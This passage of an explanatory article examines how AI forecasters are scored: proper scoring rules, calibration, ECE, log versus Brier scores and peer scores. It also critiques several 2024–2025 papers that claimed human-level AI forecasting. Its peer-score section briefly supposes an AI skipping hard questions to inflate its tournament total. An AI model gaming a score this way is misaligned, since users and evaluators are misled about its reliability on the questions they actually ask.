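| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% | 0.62 |

R² here is the squared correlation, so the best model's correlation is 0.7. If predictions and outcomes follow a bell curve, the correlation is also the share of the best idea's gain over the average idea that a researcher can expect from running the model's top pick. Suppose a researcher has 12 ideas and time to run one. On average, the best of the 12 would be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the average idea, the one Opus 5.5 ranks first would be about 1.1 better, and a random pick would be no better. A few model calls would therefore give a large improvement over picking at random.

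Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because even the best model predicted a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations for an idea that actually gained 2. This is true but could mislead a researcher choosing what to run, who sees the prediction first and needs to know what gain usually follows. The last column of the table shows this, calculated by dividing R² by the slope that Bansal and colleagues report (for Opus 5.5, 0.49 ÷ 0.61). When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain one unit larger, the actual gain was only about 0.8 larger, so its predictions are somewhat too big, not too small. An imperfect predictor would seem to underestimate the most extreme outcomes even if its predictions of each size were right on average.

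Still, the predicted sizes are much better than in the survey experiments. The spread penalty for Opus 5.5 is only about 0.03, so nearly all of its correlation counts as skill.

I would be more careful about the 0.49 itself, for two reasons. First, the researchers asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, to get outcomes in both directions. A real list contains only ideas that somebody hopes will help, so the outcomes are probably closer together and harder to rank. Second, the 0.49 is pooled across tasks with very different results. For Opus 5.5, R² ranged from 0.39 on identifying dog breeds to 0.94 on classifying toxic comments. For GPT-6 Astra, it ranged from 0.81 down to 0.02 on classifying leaves, where its ranking was nearly worthless. To find out which kind of task it has, a team could run a handful of ideas and compare the results with the predictions before trusting the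 ranking for the rest.

A model can also rank the ideas it proposes. On average, models rated their own ideas only 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models rated them, which is well within the noise.

### Cancer trials

The cancer-trial audit, *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, used 675 Phase 3 (late-stage) trials, about 75% of which ran to completion. In it, Camilla Fezzi compared the four language models with a conventional statistical model she had trained on older trials.

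| Forecaster | AUC | Brier score | Brier score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.923 | 0.101 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.874 | 0.129 | 0.123 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.868 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.767 | 0.223 | 0.148 |
| Conventional model | 0.716 | 0.159 | 0.155 |
| Base rate of older trials | 0.500 | 0.193 | – |

DeepSeek ranks the trials better than the conventional model does, but its Brier score is far worse before recalibration and slightly better after it. The other three language models beat the base rate without recalibration.

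Even Claude's forecasts did worse than a constant forecast when the question changed. Fezzi rescored the same forecasts on a narrower set, counting a trial as stopped only if the stated reason was that the treatment did not work. In this set, 94% of the trials were completions. Claude's AUC rose slightly, to 0.931, but its Brier score was 0.089, worse than the constant forecast's 0.057. Claude had been underestimating the chance of completion all along, and when nearly every trial completes, that error raises the Brier score by more than good ranking can lower it. After Platt scaling, Claude's Brier score was 0.041.

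These figures overstate how well the models would predict new trials, since the models could have seen most of the outcomes in training. On 136 trials that the registry listed as finished or stopped only after GPT-5.5's training data ended, Claude's AUC was 0.722 and GPT-5.5's was 0.647. For Gemini and DeepSeek, the uncertainty ranges included 0.5, the AUC expected from chance.

A funder with hundreds of trials could use Claude's ranking to decide which ones to phone first. The ranking would be much less useful to an investor who wants to know whether a drug works, because only 16% of the stopped trials in the full dataset stopped for lack of efficacy. Many of the others ran out of patients or money.

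### Averaging and written reasons

An AI can read people's explanations of their forecasts and estimate how good the forecasts are. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, did this with 55,463 forecasts from a US government-sponsored tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. GPT-4o scored each explanation on sixty patterns, such as whether the forecaster used past frequencies or oversimplified, and a statistical model combined the scores into one. The correlation between that score and the accuracy of a single forecast, measured against the recent crowd, was 0.19. When the researchers compared forecasters over a season, the correlation was 0.51.

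The AI's reading ability did not improve between the two figures. Karvetski and colleagues explain that averaging over many forecasts removes much of the luck. An event with a 10% chance sometimes happens, and then a good forecast gets a bad score. Forecaster A in the previous section had a correlation of only 0.25, and if 10% and 30% were the true probabilities, nobody could have done better.

Suppose an AI could measure each forecaster's skill perfectly, and that on a single question luck has 24 times the variance of skill. Averaged over n questions, luck has 24/n times the variance of skill, so the correlation between skill and average accuracy is √(1/(1 + 24/n)).

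| Questions averaged | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.90 |

The first two rows are close to the study's 0.19 and 0.51, which include only forecasters with at least ten questions. (The match is partly luck, because Karvetski and colleagues used a different accuracy measure and a separately fitted model for each figure.) Someone could therefore truthfully report a correlation of 0.20 or 0.90 for the same AI. Averaging also raises the correlations in the survey experiments, where each effect is a difference between the averages of many people's answers, and for Lippert and colleagues' experts, whose 0.87 is for the combined forecast of 119 people, not for a typical one of them.

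The relevant correlation depends on the decision. For a manager judging a single memo, it is 0.19, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. A tournament organizer choosing among people who have each written dozens of explanations can use a correlation of about 0.51.

In both cases the score is more useful for ruling out weak candidates than for identifying the best ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by the quality of their explanations. The bottom group's Brier scores were on average 0.13 worse than the crowd's, and the third group's were 0.04 worse. Within the top three groups the improvement was 0.02.

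Human readers were worse than GPT-4o at predicting accuracy from forecasters' explanations, with a correlation of 0.07 against 0.23 on the forecasts both had rated. The readers tended to rate longer explanations higher, but length had almost no relation to accuracy. Once a forecaster has a season of results, those results predict the next season's accuracy better than the explanations do, so the method is most useful for forecasters without a record.

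## What do calibration, the Brier score and the log score each reward?

Calibration, the Brier score and the log score all depend on whether the probabilities are at the right level, while correlation does not. The three measures can still rank two forecasters differently, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much, and the Brier and log scores penalize mistakes about rare events very differently.

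### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes an event has probability q cannot expect a better score from any forecast other than q, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea to at least 1952. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), such rules became a standard way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology during the 1970s.

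Some rules that look reasonable are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, so 80% on an event that happens scores 0.8. This rule rewards exaggeration. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, a forecaster who honestly says 17% scores 0.72 on average, one who says 5% scores 0.80, and one who says 0% scores 0.83.

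The Brier score does not have this problem. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, then

expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. So the Brier score is strictly proper, and the expected penalty for reporting the wrong probability is the square of the error.

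The expected log score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p, which is negative when p is below q, zero when they are equal and positive when p is above q. The expected score is therefore lowest (best) at p = q, so the log score is strictly proper too.

Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, is proper but not strictly proper, according to Gneiting and Raftery. Honest forecasts get the best expected accuracy, but overconfident forecasts on the same side of 50% do equally well. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a 60% chance, on which Alice says 60% and Bob says 100%. Both have an expected accuracy of 60%, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40. Bob's expected log score is infinite, because he gave no chance to an outcome that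 happens 40% of the time.

Accuracy is even less informative about rare events. In 1884, J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts had been correct (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Tornadoes are so rare that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would also have been right almost every time.

Skill scores are also improper in general, even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose a researcher computes a Brier skill score for each question against a reference forecast of 10%, then averages the skill scores. The reference forecast's Brier score is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so the researcher divides the forecaster's Brier score by a much smaller number when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% maximizes their expected skill score by reporting 0.3%. This incentive to misreport becomes negligible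 if the researcher first averages the Brier scores over many independent questions, then divides the forecaster's average by the reference's.

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecast has the best expected score, but not necessarily the best chance of finishing first. Paleka and colleagues show this with a long series of coin flips, where a hidden fair coin decides whether every flip has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of heads. The honest forecast for each flip is 50%, which gets a log score of 0.69 (lower is better). Someone who says 67% every time gets about 0.64 if the hidden coin favors heads and 0.87 if it favors tails, for a worse average of 0.75. But if one contestant always says 67% and another always says 33%, one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster.

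Real questions can be linked in the same way. In September 2024, a system that treated one presidential candidate's victory as certain had roughly an even chance of doing very well on questions about US politics in 2025. If a leaderboard has many AI systems, the one at the top may have made a lucky bet of this kind. Testing over several separate periods helps, because a forecaster is unlikely to get lucky every time.

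### Murphy's 1973 decomposition

Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts fifteen years before the identity that links skill to correlation. The split groups questions by the forecast they received. For group k, p_k is the forecast, o_k is the share of its questions that turned out yes, and n_k is the number of questions. N is the total number of questions and ȳ is the base rate.

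Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

- calibration error = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)²
- discrimination = Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ȳ)²
- uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Discrimination measures how far each group's observed frequency is from the overall base rate, and it is subtracted because it improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

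In the 100 questions from the discussion of correlation, forecaster B gave 30% to half of the events, of which 10% happened, and 90% to the other half, of which 30% happened. B's calibration error is 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1)² + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.20. Forecaster A gave 10% and 30% to the same two groups, so A has no calibration error. Both forecasters have a discrimination of 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.2)² + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01.

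| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Always 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Always 50% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Dividing A's discrimination by the uncertainty gives 0.0625, which equals the squared correlation. The two are always equal when a forecaster uses only two different probabilities. With more than two, the squared correlation can be lower, because it measures only how well a straight line fits the relationship between forecasts and frequencies.

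Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to get the same three numbers. The method replaces each forecast with the frequency actually observed in its group, then scores these recalibrated forecasts. Recalibrating B's forecasts turns them into A's, which score 0.15. Calibration error is the improvement from recalibrating (0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20), and discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on the base rate (0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01). The method also works for other scores. Bröcker had already proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper score has such a decomposition.

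Platt scaling and similar corrections reduce only the calibration error. As the weather-forecasting specialists Zhu and Ebert point out, they cannot improve discrimination.

The decomposition can also show that a better Brier score does not mean better forecasting. Li and colleagues applied it to Claude Opus on Polymarket questions. Some questions resolved before the end of 2024, so the model might have seen the answers in training, and others resolved after June 2025.

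| Questions | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved by the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| Resolved from July 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

Claude's Brier score was better on the later questions, although Claude was worse at telling which events would happen. The score improved because Claude was better calibrated on these questions and because their base rate was further from 50%, which makes a low score easier to get. Claude's skill relative to the base rate fell slightly, from 0.11 to 0.10. Perfect recalibration would have improved the later score only from 0.193 to 0.181, so most of what Claude lacked was knowledge about individual questions.

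### Expected calibration error

Murphy's formula needs several questions in each group, but an AI may give 13.2% to one question and 13.7% to another. If every forecast is different, each question is its own group, and the observed frequency in each group is either 0 or 1. The formula then gives every forecaster the highest possible discrimination, and its calibration term equals the whole Brier score.

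The usual fix is to put similar forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Siegert notes that if the average forecast in each bin replaces the individual forecasts, the three terms generally no longer add up to the Brier score.

Papers on AI usually report expected calibration error, or ECE, which also uses bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |average forecast in bin b − share of yes in bin b|

ECE is the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by the number of questions in each bin. On the 100 questions, A has an ECE of 0 and B has 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40. ECE does not square the gaps, so it is in the same units as the forecasts, and B's probabilities are off by 40 percentage points on average.

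The ECE depends on the bins. Suppose someone gets A's forecasts backwards, putting 30% on the group in which 10% of the events happened and 10% on the group in which 30% happened. With ten bins, the ECE is 0.20. With two bins, one below 50% and one above, all 100 forecasts fall into the same bin. Their average is 20%, the same as the share of yes answers, so the ECE is 0 even though the forecasts are backwards.

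Narrow bins can exaggerate miscalibration because luck has more influence on a bin with few questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 300 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.06 on average. ECE values from a few hundred questions therefore make most forecasters look worse calibrated than they are.

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from the Kalshi prediction market. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.12. Of the 20 questions on which its forecasts averaged 95%, 14 resolved yes, and of the 36 on which they averaged 5%, seven did. Both gaps suggest overconfidence and are probably too large to be due to luck alone.

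GPT-5.2 had the highest ECE, at 0.395, most likely because it reported how sure it was of its own answer instead of the probability of yes. It gave 50% or more to 299 of the 300 questions, although only 40% of them turned out yes. Its separate yes/no answers were right 65% of the time, while answering yes to everything would have been right only 40% of the time, so it must often have answered no and then stated a high number. Nel concludes from the ECE that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, but the high ECE is probably mainly the result of a misread instruction.

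### Why calibration alone is a poor target

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know almost nothing. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. Someone who puts 1% on each cardinal is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 does become pope. A better-informed forecaster puts 10% on each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% on each of the other 95. One of the five wins, which is a rate of 20% where the forecast was 10%, and none of the 95 wins. This forecaster therefore looks less well calibrated.

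| | 1% on everyone | 10% on five front-runners |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, with the front-runners in their own bin | 0 | 0.010 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |
| Log score | 0.056 | 0.032 |

The Brier and log scores both favor the informed forecaster, as they should.

The informed forecaster gives the front-runners a total of 50%. If one of them wins in half of all conclaves, the 10% forecasts are perfectly calibrated in the long run and look wrong here only because there was a single conclave. But the uninformed forecaster gets a perfect calibration score however many conclaves there are. Training or selecting an AI for low calibration error alone may therefore produce one that repeats base rates.

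Yang and colleagues found something similar when they compared models with market prices on 1,367 Kalshi events. Llama 4 Scout had a slightly lower ECE than the market (0.060 against 0.069) but a much worse Brier score (0.219 against 0.187). Someone choosing between them by ECE would have picked the less accurate forecaster.

### The log score

The log score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If A puts 10% on an event, A's score for it is −ln 0.1 = 2.30 if it happens and −ln 0.9 = 0.11 if it doesn't. These are the averages over the 100 questions, in nats, the unit for natural logarithms:

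| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.150 | 0.468 | 63% |
| Always 20% | 0.160 | 0.500 | 61% |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 50% |
| B | 0.350 | 1.042 | 35% |

The last column is e raised to minus the log score, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the forecaster gave to the outcomes that occurred. It is probably the easiest way to read a log score.

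The Brier and log scores rank the four forecasters in the same order. Siegert's method also decomposes the log score. B's calibration error is 1.042 − 0.468 = 0.574, A and B both have a discrimination of 0.500 − 0.468 = 0.032, and the uncertainty is 0.500.

The scores differ most when a forecaster gives a very low probability to an event that then happens:

| Forecast for an event that happens | Brier score | Log score |
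|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

If an event happens, a forecaster who said 0.1% instead of 1% gets almost the same Brier score, because that score can never exceed 1, but their log score penalty is 2.3 larger. Metaculus calculates that moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by only 0.009 if the event happens, so the move helps on average only if the true chance is above about 99.6%.

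The log score is therefore much more sensitive than the Brier score to errors in forecasts of rare events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%. The expected Brier score rises from 0.00990 to 0.00998, or less than 1%, while the expected log score rises from 0.056 to 0.070, or 25%. Someone who forecasts bank failures or wars would want an error like this to noticeably affect the score. Metaculus prefers log scores partly because one of its main goals is to forecast rare, consequential events.

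The Brier score and the log score can also rank forecasters in opposite orders. Suppose one of 20 questions turns out yes, and one forecaster put 0.1% on all 20 while another put 20% on all 20. The forecaster who said 0.1% does better on the Brier score, with 0.050 against 0.070, but worse on the log score, with 0.346 against 0.292. Putting 5% on every question would have beaten both on either score. Saying 0.1% is a bad mistake if the event is a disaster, and saying 20% is a bad one if every false alarm is expensive.

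There are also good reasons to use the Brier score. One mistake can't dominate the average, and it penalizes saying 10% when the truth is 1% as much as saying 1% when the truth is 10%. *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (Selten, 1998) shows that four desirable properties together single out the Brier score, apart from changes of scale.

On questions with more than two possible answers, the log score has another advantage, which is that it depends only on the probability given to the correct answer. Suppose three candidates run and the first wins. One forecaster gave them 50%, 50% and 0%, and another gave them 48%, 26% and 26%. The Brier score, summed over the candidates, is 0.50 for the first forecast and 0.41 for the second. The first forecaster gets the worse score despite giving the winner a higher probability, because the Brier score also depends on how the rest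 was divided among the losers. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* concludes that the Brier score ranks forecasters poorly compared with the log score.

### Clipping and wrongly settled questions

A single wrong forecast of 0% or 100% makes the average log score infinite, so researchers and platforms usually clip forecasts, replacing any probability too close to either extreme with a fixed limit. Metaculus allows yes/no forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible log score on one question is 6.9.

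The choice of limit can change the log score a lot. Suppose an AI assigns a 0% probability to 1,000 events and ten of them happen. The same forecasts get a log score of 0.056 with a limit of 1%, 0.070 with 0.1%, and 0.092 with 0.01%. Two papers' log scores are therefore hard to compare unless both state the limit.

Clipping also protects honest forecasters from wrongly settled questions. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance, but whoever settles the questions records the wrong answer 2% of the time. The recorded answer will then be yes about 2.1% of the time. An honest forecaster who says 0.1% has an expected log score of 0.146, while someone who says 2.1% does better, with 0.102. The Brier scores are almost the same, 0.0209 and 0.0205. Both scores reward predicting the recorded answer rather than the true one, but the difference is large only in the log score.

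Paleka and colleagues calculated how much clipping helps when the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a share η of the questions is settled wrongly, the best limit is 2η/(1 + 2η). With 5% settled wrongly, that is about 9%, and clipping improves the expected log score from 0.550 to 0.545. With 1%, the best limit is about 2% and the improvement is only 0.0002. The gains are small because few of these questions have probabilities near 0 or 1. On a set full of near-certain questions, a few wrong settlements could decide which forecaster scores best.

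The safest check is to look at the questions that contribute most to a forecaster's log score. There are usually only a few, and it takes little time to see whether the forecaster or the person who settled the question made the mistake.

### Scores from different sets of questions

Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations. Brier scores from different question sets can differ just because the base rates differ, and a skill score corrects for that only roughly. Even within one set, an average score may not show what a forecaster is good at.

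Paleka and colleagues give the example of a set with 50 questions that each have a 50% chance and 50 about rare events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows only these rates gets a Brier score of 0.25 on the 50% questions and 0.0475 on the rare ones, or 0.149 overall. Two forecasters could improve on this in different ways. One foresees every rare event perfectly but knows nothing more about the 50% questions. The other improves the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15 but knows nothing more about the rare ones.

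| Forecaster | 50% questions | Rare events | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the rates | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Foresees every rare event | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Is better on the 50% questions | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

Predicting rare events perfectly improves the average Brier score only half as much as predicting the 50% questions moderately better. A benchmark that ranks AI systems by average Brier score will therefore favor systems that do well on the 50% questions.

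The log score narrows the difference but doesn't reverse it. A forecaster who knows only the rates has an overall log score of 0.446. Perfect foresight about rare events lowers it to 0.347. Doing better on the 50% questions, with calibrated forecasts of about 82% and 18%, lowers it to 0.338, so the two gains are nearly equal.

Reporting skill separately for the two kinds of question avoids the problem. The forecaster who foresees every rare event has a skill of 1 on the rare events and 0 on the 50% questions. The other forecaster has a skill of 0 on the rare events and 0.4 on the 50% questions. Which of them is more useful depends on what the reader needs to decide.

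### Difficulty adjustment

If two forecasters answered all the same questions, you can compare them by averaging the difference between their scores on each question. This removes most of the effect of how hard the questions were.

On about 1,500 Polymarket questions, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 (95% interval 0.173–0.193) and the newer Opus 4.6 had 0.192 (0.181–0.203). When Li and colleagues compared the two models question by question, Opus 4.6 was worse by 0.009, with an interval of 0.001 to 0.017. This comparison can detect a difference even though the separate intervals overlap, because both models do badly on the same surprising outcomes, and comparing them on each question cancels out that shared error.

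Li and colleagues leave out questions that one of the models failed to answer. Filling in 50% for the missing forecasts would bias the comparison, because the failures were not random.

Often the forecasters have answered only some of the same questions. Difficulty adjustment estimates how hard each question was from the scores of everyone who answered it, and then asks how each forecaster would have done on a common set. In this invented example, there are three groups of equal size:

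| Forecaster | Easy questions | Shared questions | Hard questions | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.06 | 0.20 | not answered | 0.13 |
| Eli | not answered | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Dana's raw average is much better, but Eli was ahead by 0.02 on the shared questions. If he had also been ahead by 0.02 on the other questions, he would have scored 0.04 on the easy ones and Dana would have scored 0.32 on the hard ones. The adjusted averages would then be 0.193 for Dana and 0.173 for Eli.

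The adjustment assumes that Eli's lead is the same on every kind of question, which is often doubtful. If Dana had scored 0.01 on the easy questions, the method would give Eli −0.01, which is impossible for a Brier score. Forecasters can also have specialties, and someone who is better at elections may be worse at stock prices. The adjustment is also unreliable when there are few shared questions, because even a small error in the estimated lead carries over to all the others. ForecastBench uses a similar adjustment to compare AI systems with superforecasters who answered other questions.

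A market price can also serve as a measure of difficulty. Yang and colleagues point out that the same event may be very uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before the end, so raw Brier scores from different times are not comparable. For reference, they score the market price at the time of each forecast, and they leave out forecasts from the last three hours.

### The peer score

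Metaculus lets people choose which questions to answer, so its rankings use a peer score, where higher is better. For each question, the site takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, subtracts the same quantity for each of the other forecasters, averages the differences and multiplies by 100.

Suppose three people put 90%, 60% and 30% on an event, and it happens. The logarithms of their forecasts are −0.105, −0.511 and −1.204. The forecaster who said 90% is ahead of the other two by 0.405 and 1.099. The average lead is 0.752, which is multiplied by 100 to give a peer score of +75. The other two get +14 and −90. Before rounding, the peer scores on a question add up to zero. When an outcome surprises everybody, all the logarithms are low, but the differences between them may be small, so nobody gets a very negative peer score.

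Forecasters can update their forecasts, and Metaculus averages the score from the question's opening to its planned closing date. The score is zero before someone's first forecast and after an early resolution. A question about whether someone new will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If the time after resolution did not count, the early days would weigh more in the average when the answer is yes than when it is no. Forecasters could then gain by starting close to 100% and lowering their forecasts later.

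A tournament ranking adds up the peer scores and counts a skipped question as zero, so a forecaster who expects to do worse than the others on a question does best to skip it. *Scoring Rules*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, describes the same weakness in how the site Good Judgment Open compares forecasters with the community's average Brier score, which encourages people to answer only the questions on which they think they know more than the community. That may be sensible for a person with limited time, but an AI that skips the hard questions can get a high total and still be unreliable on the questions its users ask.

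A peer score also depends on who else took part. A score of +10 against professional forecasters is much harder to get than +10 against beginners, so peer scores from two tournaments are comparable only if the opponents were about equally good. A forecaster can also have a positive peer score and still be worse than the crowd because, according to Metaculus, the median of all the forecasts usually has a positive peer score too.

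## Which claims of human-level forecasting in 2024 and 2025 rested on a misleading measure?

Six papers from 2024 and 2025 reported that AI forecasts about as well as people, or better. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but the papers still show how a comparison can go wrong. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a group of twelve large language models (LLMs) rivals a human crowd. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported that its system nears the crowd and beats it in some settings. *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (Hsieh, Fu and Chen, 2024) reported that its system could outperform people. Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called their paper *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. *Evaluating LLMs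 on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that the best models had passed the crowd but not the experts. *AIA Forecaster*, from the investment firm Bridgewater, reported that its system equaled superforecasters.

| Problem | Where it came up |
|---|---|
| Too few questions | Schoenegger and colleagues (31 questions), *AIA Forecaster* (64 live markets) |
| Wrong yardstick | Halawi and colleagues (questions on which the crowd was unsure), Hsieh and colleagues (a weak market), Lu (a crowd score from other questions) |
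| Wrong measure | Schoenegger and colleagues (a very wide margin), Phan and colleagues (recalibrating only the AI), Lu (a median set against an average) |
| Leakage | Possible for Phan and colleagues and Hsieh and colleagues, apparently small in *AIA Forecaster* |

FutureSearch published a critique of the four 2024 papers in September of that year. FutureSearch disclosed a conflict of interest, since it builds forecasting systems and simple ones would make much of its work obsolete.

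### A margin of 0.081

Schoenegger and colleagues used 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and had 925 human participants. Within 48 hours of each question opening, they asked each of the twelve models for a forecast three times, then compared the median of all the answers with the median human forecast from about the same time. Nobody knew the outcomes yet, so the answers could not have leaked to the models. The researchers had registered their main analyses in advance.

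The models' median forecasts got an average Brier score of 0.20, against 0.19 for the human crowd, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.85). The models also did better than 0.25, the score from always forecasting 50% (p = 0.026).

A p-value of 0.85 does not show that the two crowds are equally good, because a test on 31 questions can easily miss a large difference. The paper's figures imply a 95% interval for the difference that goes from the models being 0.07 better than the people to 0.09 worse. For comparison, the human crowd was only 0.06 better than someone who always says 50%.

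There were also few significant differences between individual models on the same 31 questions. GPT-4 scored 0.15 and GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct scored 0.25, but after a correction for the number of comparisons, the only significant differences involved the model Coral, which scored 0.38. If "no significant difference" meant "equally good", the human crowd would be no better than GPT-3.5. The test comparing the two crowds was also less sensitive than it could have been, because it treated their scores as if they came from different questions. Comparing them question by question would probably have narrowed the interval.

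The proper way to show that two forecasters are about equally good is an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter. The forecasters pass if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

Schoenegger and colleagues ran an equivalence test after seeing the data, and the two crowds passed with a margin of 0.081 Brier points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from about −0.06 to 0.08, so the crowds would have failed with a margin of 0.07. The 0.081 margin is half a standard deviation of the scores, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. But the standard deviation of Brier scores depends heavily on how surprising the outcomes were, so it is a poor guide to how big a difference matters.

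FutureSearch worked out what else would count as equal under this margin:

- The human crowd, at 0.19, would equal someone who always says 50%, at 0.25.
- Someone who knows every answer, at 0, would equal someone who says 72% for everything that happens and 28% for everything that doesn't, at about 0.08.
- Superforecasters' combined forecasts, at 0.146, would equal those of all the participants on the site Good Judgment Open, at 0.195.

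The margin is flawed because it treats the human crowd's whole advantage over 50% as too small to matter. FutureSearch adds that the margin contradicts the paper's own finding that the models beat 50%. That isn't quite right, since a real difference can still be too small to matter.

Researchers should choose the margin based on what the forecasts are for, and fix it before seeing the data. Drug trials that test whether a new drug is about as good as an old one also need a margin. It has to be smaller than the old drug's advantage over a placebo, and is commonly set at half that advantage. Here, always forecasting 50% is the equivalent of the placebo. The human crowd's advantage over it was 0.06, so the margin should be at most about 0.03. The interval from −0.06 to 0.08 is far too wide for that margin, and narrowing it enough would take many more questions.

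Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "quite wide". They also thank two of the FutureSearch critics for helping them find and correct a coding error in the equivalence test. But the study's title still said that the models "rival human crowd accuracy" when *Science Advances* published it in November 2024.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* also attributes the tie to the human forecasts being easy to match. It describes them as one-off judgments by generalists who did not interact, unlike market traders, who bet repeatedly and react to one another. This is only partly true of the tournament. For 15 of the 31 questions, the researchers collected the human forecast before Metaculus had shown participants the crowd's forecast, but for the other 16, participants could see it. In both cases, participants had about two days at most, much less than a market usually gets.

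### "Nears the crowd"

Halawi and colleagues tested their system on 914 questions from five forecasting platforms, at up to five dates per question, which gave them the sample size that the previous study lacked. The system writes search queries, retrieves and summarizes news articles, and averages six forecasts. Three come from GPT-4 and three from a version they trained on examples of reasoning that had beaten the crowd.

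The system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149. GPT-4 without any of these additions scored 0.208, so the system closed about half the gap to the crowd. That was impressive progress for early 2024, but the crowd was still clearly better, by ten times the standard error of either score. FutureSearch considers this by far the best of the four papers and mainly objects to the wording, because the paper describes a lead of more than 0.02 over the 50% baseline as large but says a system 0.03 behind the crowd "nears" it.

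The claim that the system surpassed the crowd in some settings is weaker. The researchers searched an earlier set of 840 questions for conditions under which the system did well compared with the crowd, and found three: the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the date was one of the first three, and the system had found at least five relevant articles. They then applied these conditions to the 914 test questions.

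| Condition | System | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| First three dates | 0.186 | 0.162 |
| At least five articles | 0.175 | 0.142 |
| All three conditions | 0.240 | 0.247 |

The system beat the crowd only where both scores were close to 0.25. A well-calibrated crowd that gives forecasts between 30% and 70% has an expected Brier score between 0.21 and 0.25, so restricting the comparison to that range selects the questions about which the crowd knows least. Only 22% of the forecasts met all three conditions.

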